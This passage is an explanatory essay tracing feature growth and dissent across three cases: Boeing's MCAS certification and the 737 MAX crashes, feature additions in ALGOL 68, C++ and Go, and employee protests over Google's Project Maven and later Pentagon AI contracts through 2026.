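On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the MCAS redesign won approval, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the original version much more accurately than the new one. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud charges.

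Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later defended the omission by saying that manuals should contain only what pilots find useful. That rule is sensible for equipment that works in the background, but Boeing was relying on pilots to counter MCAS if it malfunctioned. They could do this more reliably if they knew what it was.

In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours. The next month Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training. Forkner wrote in March 2017 that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator.

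The training target clearly influenced how Boeing described MCAS. It is harder to establish whether it also influenced the replies about faulty sensors and repeated activation, because the replies that the committee quotes are about engineering and pilots' reactions. Still, the target discouraged changes that pilots would have to learn about. In 2012 Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS but combined it with the existing speed trim warning. The light would have shown when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated by mistake, but it would have told pilots that MCAS existed.

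### An engineer who wanted an addition

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint that the company had left synthetic airspeed out of the MAX. Synthetic airspeed is a computer estimate of the aircraft's speed that can be used to check the measured speed, and Boeing's 787 already had a version of it. HeraldNet reports from the complaint that managers twice rejected the idea because of its cost and "potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal rejected it a third time, citing the same objections.

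The sources give slightly different dates. The committee places an engineer's request in 2013, while HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 MAX* dates Ewbank's effort to 2014. Ewbank filed the ethics complaint only after the second crash.

Synthetic airspeed was not part of MCAS, but Connecticut Public (2019) reported that it might have stopped MCAS from acting on data from one faulty sensor. Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max* notes that Ewbank was not sure it would have prevented the crashes, and in a later letter he said only that it might have. The managers' objections about cost and training may have been accurate, and it is hard to say whether the system could have prevented the crashes, but Ewbank had a good case for at least studying it.

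His complaint also shows the limits of a general rule against feature growth. Boeing already had a fairly strict rule against additions that might require more pilot training, which was a reason not to add synthetic airspeed. But under the same rule, MCAS could stay and gain authority as long as Boeing did not present it as new.

Another complaint was about production. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to its general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". By his account, when they later met, he said the military would stop work over such problems, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The first crash came three months after that meeting, but it is weak evidence about the factory because the sensor that failed was a refurbished part that an airline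 mechanic had fitted the day before.

### The crashes, the redesign and the law

The aircraft belonged to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On its first flight with the replacement sensor, a false reading activated MCAS. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. On 29 October 2018 another crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

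The crew on the earlier flight handled the failure with help from a third pilot, and the next crew had no record of what had worked. Boeing could cite the earlier flight as evidence that pilots could handle the failure, but these differences weaken that evidence.

In the following days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions that did not name MCAS. An FAA assessment in December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing argued that pilots needed only Level A training on MCAS, but on 1 March 2019 the FAA warned the company that this might not be enough. Nine days later another faulty reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX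 on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

In its preliminary summary of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing employees had raised both subjects in 2015 and 2016. The new MCAS uses both sensors. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the system no longer operates repeatedly and that Boeing also changed the flight-control computer extensively. Boeing limited the function's authority so that pilots can always keep control with the column. The company itself recommended simulator training in January 2020, and the FAA required it when it cleared the MAX to fly again that November.

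The inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* adds that the certification process was inadequate for new systems on older models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had similarly found that the rule for modified aircraft handled separate changes well but did not adequately cover their combined effects. Some reviewers wanted the FAA to evaluate every change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

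Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how it can fail. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The law also prohibits supervisors from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA.

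Boeing could still have given MCAS more authority under this law, but it would have had to explain the change to the FAA. Another provision required modern crew-alerting systems, which the 737 lacks, on airliners the FAA certified after December 2022. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted the remaining versions of the MAX on the condition that Boeing add other safety equipment.

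## Programming languages: ALGOL 68, C++ and Go

Boeing gave MCAS more authority without some of its reviewers noticing. Programming language designers usually propose new features openly, often in public papers, so it is easier to see who objected and why. A feature here is something the rules of the language allow a programmer to write.

Languages are also a severe test because their features are hard to remove. Deleting a feature breaks the programs that use it. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1980) warned that designers can always add an omitted feature later, once they understand it, but can never remove one that they included too early.

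### How features interact

A new feature can also conflict with existing ones. Lindsey's *A History of ALGOL 68* gives a small example from that language, which a committee designed in the 1960s. Programmers could write an array, which is a list of values, by putting the values in brackets, so `(1, 2)` was an array of two numbers. They also used brackets for grouping, as in ordinary arithmetic, so `(1)` was the number 1. Although each rule was clear by itself, together they left no way to write an array with one element.

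The designers therefore needed a third rule, which they called rowing. If a program supplied a single value where an array belonged, the language turned the value into a one-element array. Rowing also solved the same problem in text, where `"AB"` was a string but `"A"` was a single character. Lindsey, who later helped write the language's revised definition, calls rowing "clearly a mistake" and suggests that a new kind of bracket would have been better. An early manual for the later language Ada had the same fault.

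The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of features. Each of n features can meet n − 1 others, but counting this way counts every pair twice, so:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

Ten features make 45 pairs to check, and 20 make 190. The tenth feature adds 9 pairs and the hundredth adds 99, even if the two features are equally simple.

Most pairs of features never cause trouble, and good design can reduce the number that do. Aad van Wijngaarden, the chief designer of ALGOL 68, relied on a principle called orthogonality, under which every meaningful combination of features should work by the same general rule. References, for example, are values that hold the location of another value. Hoare wanted them to point only to records, which are groups of related values, but van Wijngaarden let them point to anything, including other references. His version allowed more combinations but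 had fewer exceptions, and according to Lindsey it considerably simplified how programs pass values to procedures.

### ALGOL 68 and the minority report

ALGOL 60 was a language for numerical work. In 1962 its designers handed responsibility for it to a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), which began serious work on a successor in 1965. That October the group considered a draft by the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, which incorporated a proposal by Hoare, and a short, difficult paper by van Wijngaarden.

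Hoare had a recent reason to distrust ambitious projects. At Elliott Brothers, a British computer manufacturer, he had been responsible for a software project that the company abandoned after more than thirty man-years of work. Its new compiler, the program that translates a language into machine instructions, at first processed two characters a second, while the old one processed about a thousand. By Hoare's account, the working group set aside Wirth's draft for van Wijngaarden's more ambitious design one week after the project's inquest. But according to Lindsey's reading of the minutes, the group formally adopted only van Wijngaarden's notation for describing a language and spent most of the week discussing Wirth and Hoare's proposals.

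The language then grew. In Warsaw in 1966, Hoare tried several times to limit it to roughly what he and Wirth had proposed, or to what everybody could agree on, but the group agreed to consider operator overloading, which lets programmers give a symbol such as `+` a new meaning for their own kinds of data. In his lecture, Hoare cites this as an example of the group's appetite for complexity. But Lindsey says Hoare had wanted the language's definition to make more use of overloading, so perhaps he liked the feature better in a smaller language.

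When a colleague asked for a new feature, Van Wijngaarden would first say it was too late, then tell him to write the necessary rules himself. Lindsey writes that at the next meeting Van Wijngaarden would show "with great glee" how he had rebuilt the whole document around the feature. This made each addition fit better, but other members had to keep learning a new document.

A full draft appeared in February 1968 and caused an uproar. Wirth resigned from the group, and so did Peter Naur, who had edited the ALGOL 60 report. In December the remaining members met in Munich to decide whether to send the language to IFIP for publication, and they spent much of the week on a covering letter that admitted to a "division of opinion". The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Mijn laatste verslag van een bijeenkomst van W.G.2.1* ("My last report of a meeting of W.G.2.1"), recalled a trial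 vote of about 34 to 2 in favour of the letter. He blamed van Wijngaarden for bringing in, on the last morning, a new version that a solid minority could not accept. The group still approved the letter by a substantial majority, and Hoare himself had helped to propose the motion to send it with the report.

In the last hour, seven members, including Dijkstra and Hoare, produced a dissent. Jan Garwick added his name by post later that month. In *Minority Report*, Dijkstra, Duncan and colleagues (1970) judged both the language and the method of describing it to be failed experiments. They took the "sheer size" of the defining document as evidence that the method had failed. They thought a new language should help programmers with the hardest part of their job, creating complicated programs that work reliably. In their view, ALGOL 68 reflected much the same idea of the programmer's job as languages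 had ten years earlier, so it was "obsolete" as a tool. They asked IFIP not to publish the language, or at least to print their objections with it.

The ALGOL 68 Minority Report was only partly an argument against feature growth. Its complaint about size concerned the document defining the language, and it named no feature to remove. Lindsey found that the signatories had different motives. Hoare disliked the language, Dijkstra had become more interested in how to write correct programs than in any language, and most of the others objected mainly to the description. Dijkstra thought about four more members would have signed if the report had not called the language obsolete, which would have brought the total to about a dozen.

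The working group accepted the dissent, as its earlier agreements required, and asked the committee above it to publish the text alongside the language. That committee refused to forward it. IFIP's General Assembly authorised publication of ALGOL 68 by postal vote in March 1969, without the voters having received the dissent through the official route. Hoare called this suppression, although the dissent did appear separately in the *ALGOL Bulletin*, the group's own periodical.

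Leaving was relatively easy for the dissenters because none of them gave up a salary. IFIP had little money, and the members' employers paid for them to attend. Hoare attended no further meetings. The dissenters' interests led to a proposal for a new working group on programming methodology, which IFIP later established. Dijkstra noticed that many members of the old group seemed envious, and he and his allies had difficulty stopping the chairman from opening the new group to all of them. Wirth had meanwhile turned his and Hoare's draft into a working language, ALGOL W, which Hoare considered a worthy predecessor of Pascal.

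ALGOL 68 never became widely used, though it had loyal users, especially in Britain. Lindsey blames the shortage of compilers, which he traces to a few trouble spots that made the language hard to implement. He denies that the language was too big, pointing out that PL/I and Ada were bigger. He is sympathetic to ALGOL 68, but his explanation partly supports its critics, because a few awkward interactions were enough to delay compilers for everyone.

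The group's revision in the 1970s also cut the automatic conversions, the family of rules that includes rowing, from eight to six. One of the two it dropped had complicated the grammar and failed to do what its designers intended. Hoare's claim that designers can never remove a feature was therefore too strong, at least for a young language with few existing programs to break. He admitted that the revision was a great improvement, although he thought the basic flaws remained.

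### What Hoare got right and wrong

Hoare had also worked on the standard for PL/I, a language that IBM meant to serve both commercial and scientific users. He observed that as programmers implemented each feature, its description filled with footnotes restricting its use and warning of "interaction effects with all the other features". PL/I's designers had made about seven thousand corrections by the time they offered it for standardisation in 1968, and the standard appeared only in 1976, after twelve more editions.

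He urged them to simplify it and hoped that the PL/I project would collapse. When it did not, he came to think that enough money could make almost any software sell. He argued that reliability was the one quality money could not buy, because a programmer cannot be sure of one part of a program if its correctness depends on every other part having avoided the language's traps. This argument is persuasive despite PL/I's commercial success, since a language can sell well and still be hard to use safely.

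Hoare's main target in 1980 was Ada, which the US Department of Defense was sponsoring. He had advised the project since 1975 and thought it had sacrificed simplicity for power. He believed that careful pruning could still produce a good subset, but the sponsors had ruled out subsets. The features he called dangerous included exception handling, which lets a program leave its normal sequence of instructions when something goes wrong. Lindsey later listed exception handling among the things a new language needed to be accepted. Many designers evidently disagreed with Hoare about it, though the creators of Go later sided with him.

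The lecture also describes a successful refusal. In 1963 Hoare relayed a request from Elliott's customers to be able to use variables in ALGOL without declaring them first. His colleagues politely rejected it because declarations help the computer catch mistakes such as misspelt names, and Hoare came to agree with them.

### C++ and the Vasa

C++ had been growing for decades when its creator, Bjarne Stroustrup, warned the committee that standardises it against adding too much. *Remember the Vasa!* (Stroustrup, 2018) listed 43 papers that might significantly change how people write C++, and these were less than half of the proposals under discussion. He wrote that many of them made sense individually, but "together they are insanity to the point of endangering the future of C++".

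If each paper had proposed one feature, the new features would have formed 903 pairs with each other. In a language that already had, say, 100 features, they would have formed another 4,300 pairs with the old ones. Stroustrup did not do this calculation, but he complained that hardly any paper discussed at length how its feature would work with others in ordinary code. Few described experience of using or teaching the feature, and hardly any dealt seriously with objections. He thought "about 150 cooks" were working without shared goals.

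The Vasa was a Swedish warship that sank on its first voyage, in 1628, after its builders enlarged the design to carry more guns and statues. C++ committee members had used the story as a warning since the early 1990s, when they estimated that accepting every reasonable extension would more than double the size of the language. Stroustrup did not take it as an argument against all growth. He wrote that the Vasa, as first designed, would have had too few guns for its purpose, and that recent research suggested a slightly longer and wider hull would have kept it stable. He concluded that designers should build a solid foundation, learn from experience and test thoroughly.

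Stroustrup himself marked five of the 43 papers as ones he supported and mentioned other features that he was working on but had not brought to that meeting. He was open about these preferences, and somebody can sensibly support five additions while believing that 43 are too many, though a colleague could fairly have answered that everyone on the committee wanted restraint for other people's proposals. It is harder for 150 people to choose which five to add. He and four other members had tried to help with this a month earlier in *Direction for ISO C++* (Dawes, Hinnant and colleagues, 2018), which set out long-term aims for the language and suggested priorities for the next standard, C++20. They could advise the committee but had no veto.

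The committee kept adding major features. C++20 gained modules (a new way of dividing up a program) and coroutines (functions that can pause and resume), both of which Stroustrup had supported. C++20 also gained a text-formatting library from his list, and C++23 added another listed feature, a type that holds either a result or an error.

A contract is a condition that a programmer attaches to a function, for example that a square-root function must receive a non-negative number. Stroustrup supported the contracts proposal in 2018, and the committee voted contracts into the draft of C++20 that year. It removed them in 2019 after members failed to agree on late changes. In February 2025 the committee voted a redesigned version into the draft of C++26, this time with Stroustrup among the opponents.

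One dispute was about how contracts interact with separate compilation. A C++ program may ignore a broken contract, report it and continue, or stop, depending on how someone compiles it. But programmers compile the parts of a large program separately. If two parts contain the same function, one compiled with checking on and the other with it off, the finished program may keep only one copy, and the programmer may not know which. Supporters replied that a modest first version would be useful and that the committee could extend it later. Critics, like Hoare before them, doubted that the committee could repair a fundamental mistake once people relied on the feature.

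C++ has not failed. Stroustrup's *Thriving in a Crowded and Changing World* puts the number of C++ developers at about 3 million in 2006 and 4.5 million in 2020. But nearly all of that growth came before C++20 was in use, so it is little evidence of whether the features he warned about did any harm. He also gave no date by which they would. His warning is hard to test because a language can lose coherence gradually and still keep its users, many of whom have too much existing code to switch.

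### Go and its three vetoes

Other programmers left C++ and built a rival, Go. In September 2007 Rob Pike, who had objected to `cat -v` more than twenty years earlier, was working on a very large C++ program at Google that took about 45 minutes to compile. While he waited, he went to a talk by members of the C++ committee, who described around 35 planned features in an hour. In *Less is exponentially more*, Pike (2012) recalled wondering whether the committee really thought that C++ had too few features. Before his next compilation had finished, he and his colleagues Robert Griesemer and Ken Thompson had decided to do something about it.

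Go's three founders set a rule that each of them could veto any feature. Thompson told DDJ, a programming magazine, that "all three of us had to be talked into every feature in the language". They had this power because they had started the project themselves, whereas Colonel Boyd had no such power over the F-16.

The result, Go, had no exceptions, no hierarchy of types and no arithmetic on memory addresses. The founders did accept some features, including built-in support for running several tasks at once and automatic memory management. They released Go publicly in November 2009. *Go at Google* (Pike, 2012) notes that they declared it stable with version 1 in early 2012.

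Pike had expected C++ programmers to switch to Go, but most newcomers came from Python and Ruby. He concluded that C++ programmers had fought hard for precise control and did not want to give it up. He presented this partly as a difference in philosophy, though some C++ programmers surely had practical reasons. Go does not let them free memory by hand, for example, and Pike conceded that Go programs might not be quite as fast. His smaller language attracted many programmers but did not solve the problem of C++'s growth.

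In *Simplicity is Complicated*, Pike (2015) later attributed some of that growth to languages borrowing features from one another. He recalled a conference where he heard about new versions of several languages, including Java, JavaScript and C++, that were "converging into a single huge language". Designers can justify copying a popular feature by pointing to its success elsewhere, but that success is poor evidence of how it will fit with another language's features.

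### Generics

Go's best-known omission was generics, which let a programmer write code once and use it with several types of data. Reversing a list of numbers takes the same steps as reversing a list of names, but without generics the programmer must usually write the function twice or give up some of the computer's checks on types. When a user said they could not imagine working without generics, Pike called this "an odd remark" and said that he spent very little of his own time on such problems.

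In the Go team's annual surveys, the lack of generics was for a while the most common complaint, ahead of the language's clumsy error handling. Go's maintainers added generics in 2022, ten years after version 1.

The founders' caution about generics had mixed results. Users spent years writing repetitive code, and the team eventually found their complaint justified enough to act on. But the delay gave the designers time to find a version that most people could accept. Generics were also easier to accept than a change that affects everyone's code, because programmers can ignore them. Griesemer (2025), writing on the Go Blog about error-handling syntax, says that nobody has to use generics and that programmers can often call generic code without noticing.

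### The decision to stop

Error handling is an addition of the second sort. A Go function that might fail usually returns an error value, and the programmer checks it with an ordinary `if` statement:

```
x, err := strconv.Atoi(a)
if err != nil {
    return err
}
```

The first line tries to convert text into a number, and the other three pass any error back to the calling code. Griesemer gives an example of a function with ten lines in its body, only four of which do what he considers real work. Complaints about this kind of error handling have topped the team's surveys for years, except when generics came first. Surveys cannot measure how much an addition would help, and buyers in other markets often want features that they later do not use. Go programmers, though, at least write these checks every day.

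The Go team made three serious attempts to shorten them:

- In 2018 it proposed two new keywords, `check` and `handle`, but decided that the design was too complicated.
- In 2019 it proposed a simpler function, `try`. The discussion ran to almost 900 comments. Many people objected that `try` could make a function return from the middle of a long expression, where a reader might not notice.
- In 2024 it proposed a question mark, borrowed from the language Rust. In small informal studies, most programmers guessed correctly what the mark did. Commenters again asked for many different adjustments, and the proposal did not win broad support.

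Users sent in hundreds more ideas. On 3 June 2025 Griesemer announced that the team would stop pursuing new syntax for error handling for the foreseeable future and would close all such proposals without further investigation.

Some of his reasons are practical. A change to the language means changing code, documentation and tools, and the team is small. Editing software can already write the repetitive checks. Almost every Go programmer, including those who like the present notation, would have to adopt a new one to keep up with normal style. He also argues that the checks take up a smaller share of the code when programmers add useful information to an error instead of just passing it on. At a Google conference in 2025, every Go user the team asked was firmly against a change, though he concedes this group was too small to be representative.

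The case for changing Go's error handling remains strong. Griesemer acknowledges that the Go team, which says it takes its surveys seriously, has left the leading complaint unresolved. He also accepts that a visible keyword might help reviewers see that a program handles an error. The blog post *No Error Handling For You* (2025) goes further, arguing that any of the proposals would have been better than doing nothing. It blames users' inability to extend the language themselves, which leaves them dependent on official approval. If users could extend Go, they would no longer need that approval, but different teams might then write code that others found hard to read.

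Go's decision process had changed by then. Under the proposal process, a large community tries to reach general agreement, and if that fails, the lead designers try to reach a consensus among themselves. This favours leaving the language unchanged. If 75 of 100 users want new syntax but divide equally between three designs, each design has only 25 supporters and none comes close to a consensus. Something like this may have happened with error handling, but Griesemer doubts that there was overwhelming support for changing the language at all.

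The rule that kept unnecessary features out of Go may also have made the special syntax harder to add. Griesemer thinks few people would be arguing about it if Go had included it early on, and that after 15 years the opportunity has passed. If he is right, Hoare was too confident that designers can always add an omitted feature later.

Leaving it out had also complicated another part of Go. In the example above, `:=` creates new variables, and programmers like to use the name `err` for every error, so a second check in the same function would create `err` twice. The designers added a special rule to allow this, and Griesemer says better support for error handling might have made the rule unnecessary.

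## Google's Project Maven and the military use of AI

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to adapt the company's existing image-recognition tools for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme for analysing drone footage. They persuaded Google to give up the contract within about three months, but eight years later it agreed to supply much more capable AI for classified military work.

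### What the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reported that it initially wanted software that could identify objects in as many as 38 categories. Programmers train such software on images that people have labelled, and it can then take over the early steps of an analyst's work:

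1. The software detects an object in the video.
2. It classifies the object, for example as a truck.
3. It tracks the object from one frame to the next.
4. An analyst checks the result and decides whether it matters.
5. A commander decides whether to attack.

Google's team worked on the first three steps, with only limited tracking. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But each step supplies information for the next, so software that finds trucks for an analyst can also help a commander find trucks to bomb. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal timeline in which Google's engineers were already considering "more challenging use-cases".

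Google told reporters that it was providing open-source software, which anyone can download, for use on unclassified data. This left out much of the company's involvement. According to the timeline, Google staff visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and they worked with the military on its interface.

### How employees found out

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal. The terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. In leaked emails from that month, Aileen Black of the defence sales team wrote that Google would earn $15 million over 18 months and that spending could grow to $250 million a year. She linked the deal to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a planned contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist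 at Google Cloud, worried that the press would report that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to leak and suggested announcing it first, but Google never did.

Most employees outside the cloud division first heard about Maven in February 2018, through internal message boards and mailing lists. Diane Greene, who ran the division, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but in June she admitted that the figure was wrong. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), she said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". The secrecy gave the protesters a second grievance, which even colleagues with no objection to military work could share.

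### The letter, the resignations and the "Group of Nine"

Employees wrote an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April (excerpted by the think tank CNAS), Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in May, and Firstpost later reported more than 4,600. A company spokesman said that most people had signed before Google could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may be true of the first 3,100, but about 1,500 more signed afterwards. Still, 4,000 people were only about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff.

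At least 13 employees resigned. Some opposed all military work, and others thought people rather than algorithms should do such sensitive analysis. Several told Gizmodo that executives had become less willing to listen.

Earlier that year, some engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Maven did not depend on it, but Google needed it to compete for more sensitive contracts such as JEDI. BNN Bloomberg's account relies on anonymous sources, who disagreed about what the refusal achieved. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had postponed the feature, and another said that the engineers had only reduced its scope. Google could have found other people to build it, since it was not technically difficult. The refusal was therefore much weaker than a veto, but colleagues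 celebrated the engineers as the "Group of Nine", and the sources believed that the group had helped set off the larger protest.

### The arguments in 2018

The signatories thought Google should stay out of war altogether. They argued that billions of people trusted the company and that the contract would damage its reputation and its ability to recruit. Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that her assurance excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications" and that the military could easily use the technology for such tasks later (IT-Online, 2018).

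Managers answered that the work was "non-offensive", that people would review the images the software flagged, and that it would save lives and spare analysts tedious work. These may have been fair descriptions of Maven in 2018, but they did not cover how the military might use the software later, over which Google would have little control.

Pentagon officials appealed to national defence. General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised companies that worked in China but would not work for the US military. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the military would use AI with or without Google. He warned that if the best engineers refused, the Pentagon would hire "somebody who is far less capable", whose mistakes could endanger American troops.

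Lynch's two points are in some tension. Google's refusal would make little difference to the military if another company could do the work equally well. If none could, the refusal might delay the technology, as many protesters presumably hoped, but it might also lead to worse software and more mistakes. The Center for Public Integrity reported that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over, so Google could not have stopped Maven by leaving, though it is harder to tell whether the work suffered.

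The letter's signatories had anticipated the argument about other firms, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. This is a claim about what Google itself should take part in, so it can be right even if another firm does the work.

Their warning about later use was at least partly right. Palantir, a software company, now sells the military a system under the Maven name that helps people identify potential targets. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting does not establish whether Google's own models select targets on their own. It also reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Maven, has questioned whether the military is adopting AI too quickly to test it properly.

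### Google's decision and its AI principles

On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google would complete the existing contract and let it expire in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Android Authority (2018) reported that she also said the backlash had been bad for the company.

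Six days later Google published a set of AI principles. It said it would not design or deploy AI for:

- technology likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, or other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating injury;
- surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms";
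- technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Its restrictions were much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the signatories had wanted. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to analyse video, and a critic could have replied that it directly facilitated air strikes. The company left such questions to internal reviewers.

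The protest also had some effect at the Pentagon. Officials had been discussing whether to tell weapons engineers more clearly that department policy allowed autonomous functions. The dispute halted that discussion, at least temporarily, and the Pentagon ordered an ethics review by an outside advisory board.

### How long the win lasted

Google did not leave Maven completely. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, who wrote that another company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. That July The Intercept reported that a Google-funded start-up was helping the US Army analyse battlefield drone footage. Some Google employees saw such investments as a way around the company's promise to vet military uses.

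In 2021 Google sought part of another large military cloud contract. According to Fortune (2021), Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that Google's management had been "caught flat-footed" by the 2018 protest and suggested that it was now better prepared. He also claimed that Google's military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. The protesters did not speak for everyone at Google, though some veterans may have agreed with them.

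Protest later became riskier. In April 2024 Google fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel. Google said that the work was not directed at highly sensitive or classified tasks relevant to weapons. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid told Fortune (2024) that no executive had responded to its concerns in three years. The Nimbus protests included sit-ins, which disrupt an office more than a petition does, so the comparison with 2018 is imperfect. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts. They made up about 5 per cent of its staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

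On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, TechRadar reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post attributing the change to global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Pentagon officials had used much the same argument in 2018, but this time Google's leaders accepted it. By December 2025, all defence personnel had access to a Pentagon platform that ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

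### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful purpose"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Anthropic demanded guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the negotiations collapsed. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

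The word "lawful" mattered because the law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can buy personal information from data brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon's position was partly reasonable. An elected government answers to voters and courts for its military operations, and commanders have good reason not to depend on a supplier that can forbid a particular use.

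Anthropic's refusal was company policy, but employees at Google and OpenAI pressed their own managers to adopt similar limits. More than 900 people at Google publicly asked the company to support Anthropic's position. OpenAI had said it supported the same limits, but then signed its own Pentagon contract. Some of its employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The employees' influence cannot be separated from the customers', but together they achieved more than Google's staff did.

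On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise prevent harmful uses, because it might never learn of them. Google signed a classified contract the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
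- The system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
- Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the wording about surveillance and weapons is not binding, so a military user who ignored it would be going against Google's wishes but not breaking the contract. OpenAI said it had kept full control of its own safety systems. A Google spokesperson described the new contract as an extension of an existing one. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* reports that Google told The Information it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies.

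Several employees then left. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and resigned in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign one, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori had worked on electricity grids, which suggests that the unease had spread beyond people whose work had an obvious military use. Google replied that it reviewed such contracts consistently, offered employees safe ways to raise concerns and prohibited retaliation.

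### Why employees had less power in 2026

Maven was relatively easy for Google to give up. The contract was small by Google's standards and had an expiry date, so the company could leave without breaking it. Google had also avoided much military work before. It had withdrawn a robotics company it owned from a Pentagon competition and cut some of a satellite company's defence contracts, according to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. Google also needed engineers to adapt image recognition to drone footage, so they had some power to delay the work by refusing to do it.

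That power is weaker with a general-purpose model, because the people who improve Gemini for ordinary customers may also improve it for the military, whether they want to or not. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the military might use "the things I've pushed to improve" to harm people, with too little oversight.

Refusal had also become riskier for Google. It could lose business to OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that it might punish a company that refused. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers. She said Google had also made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

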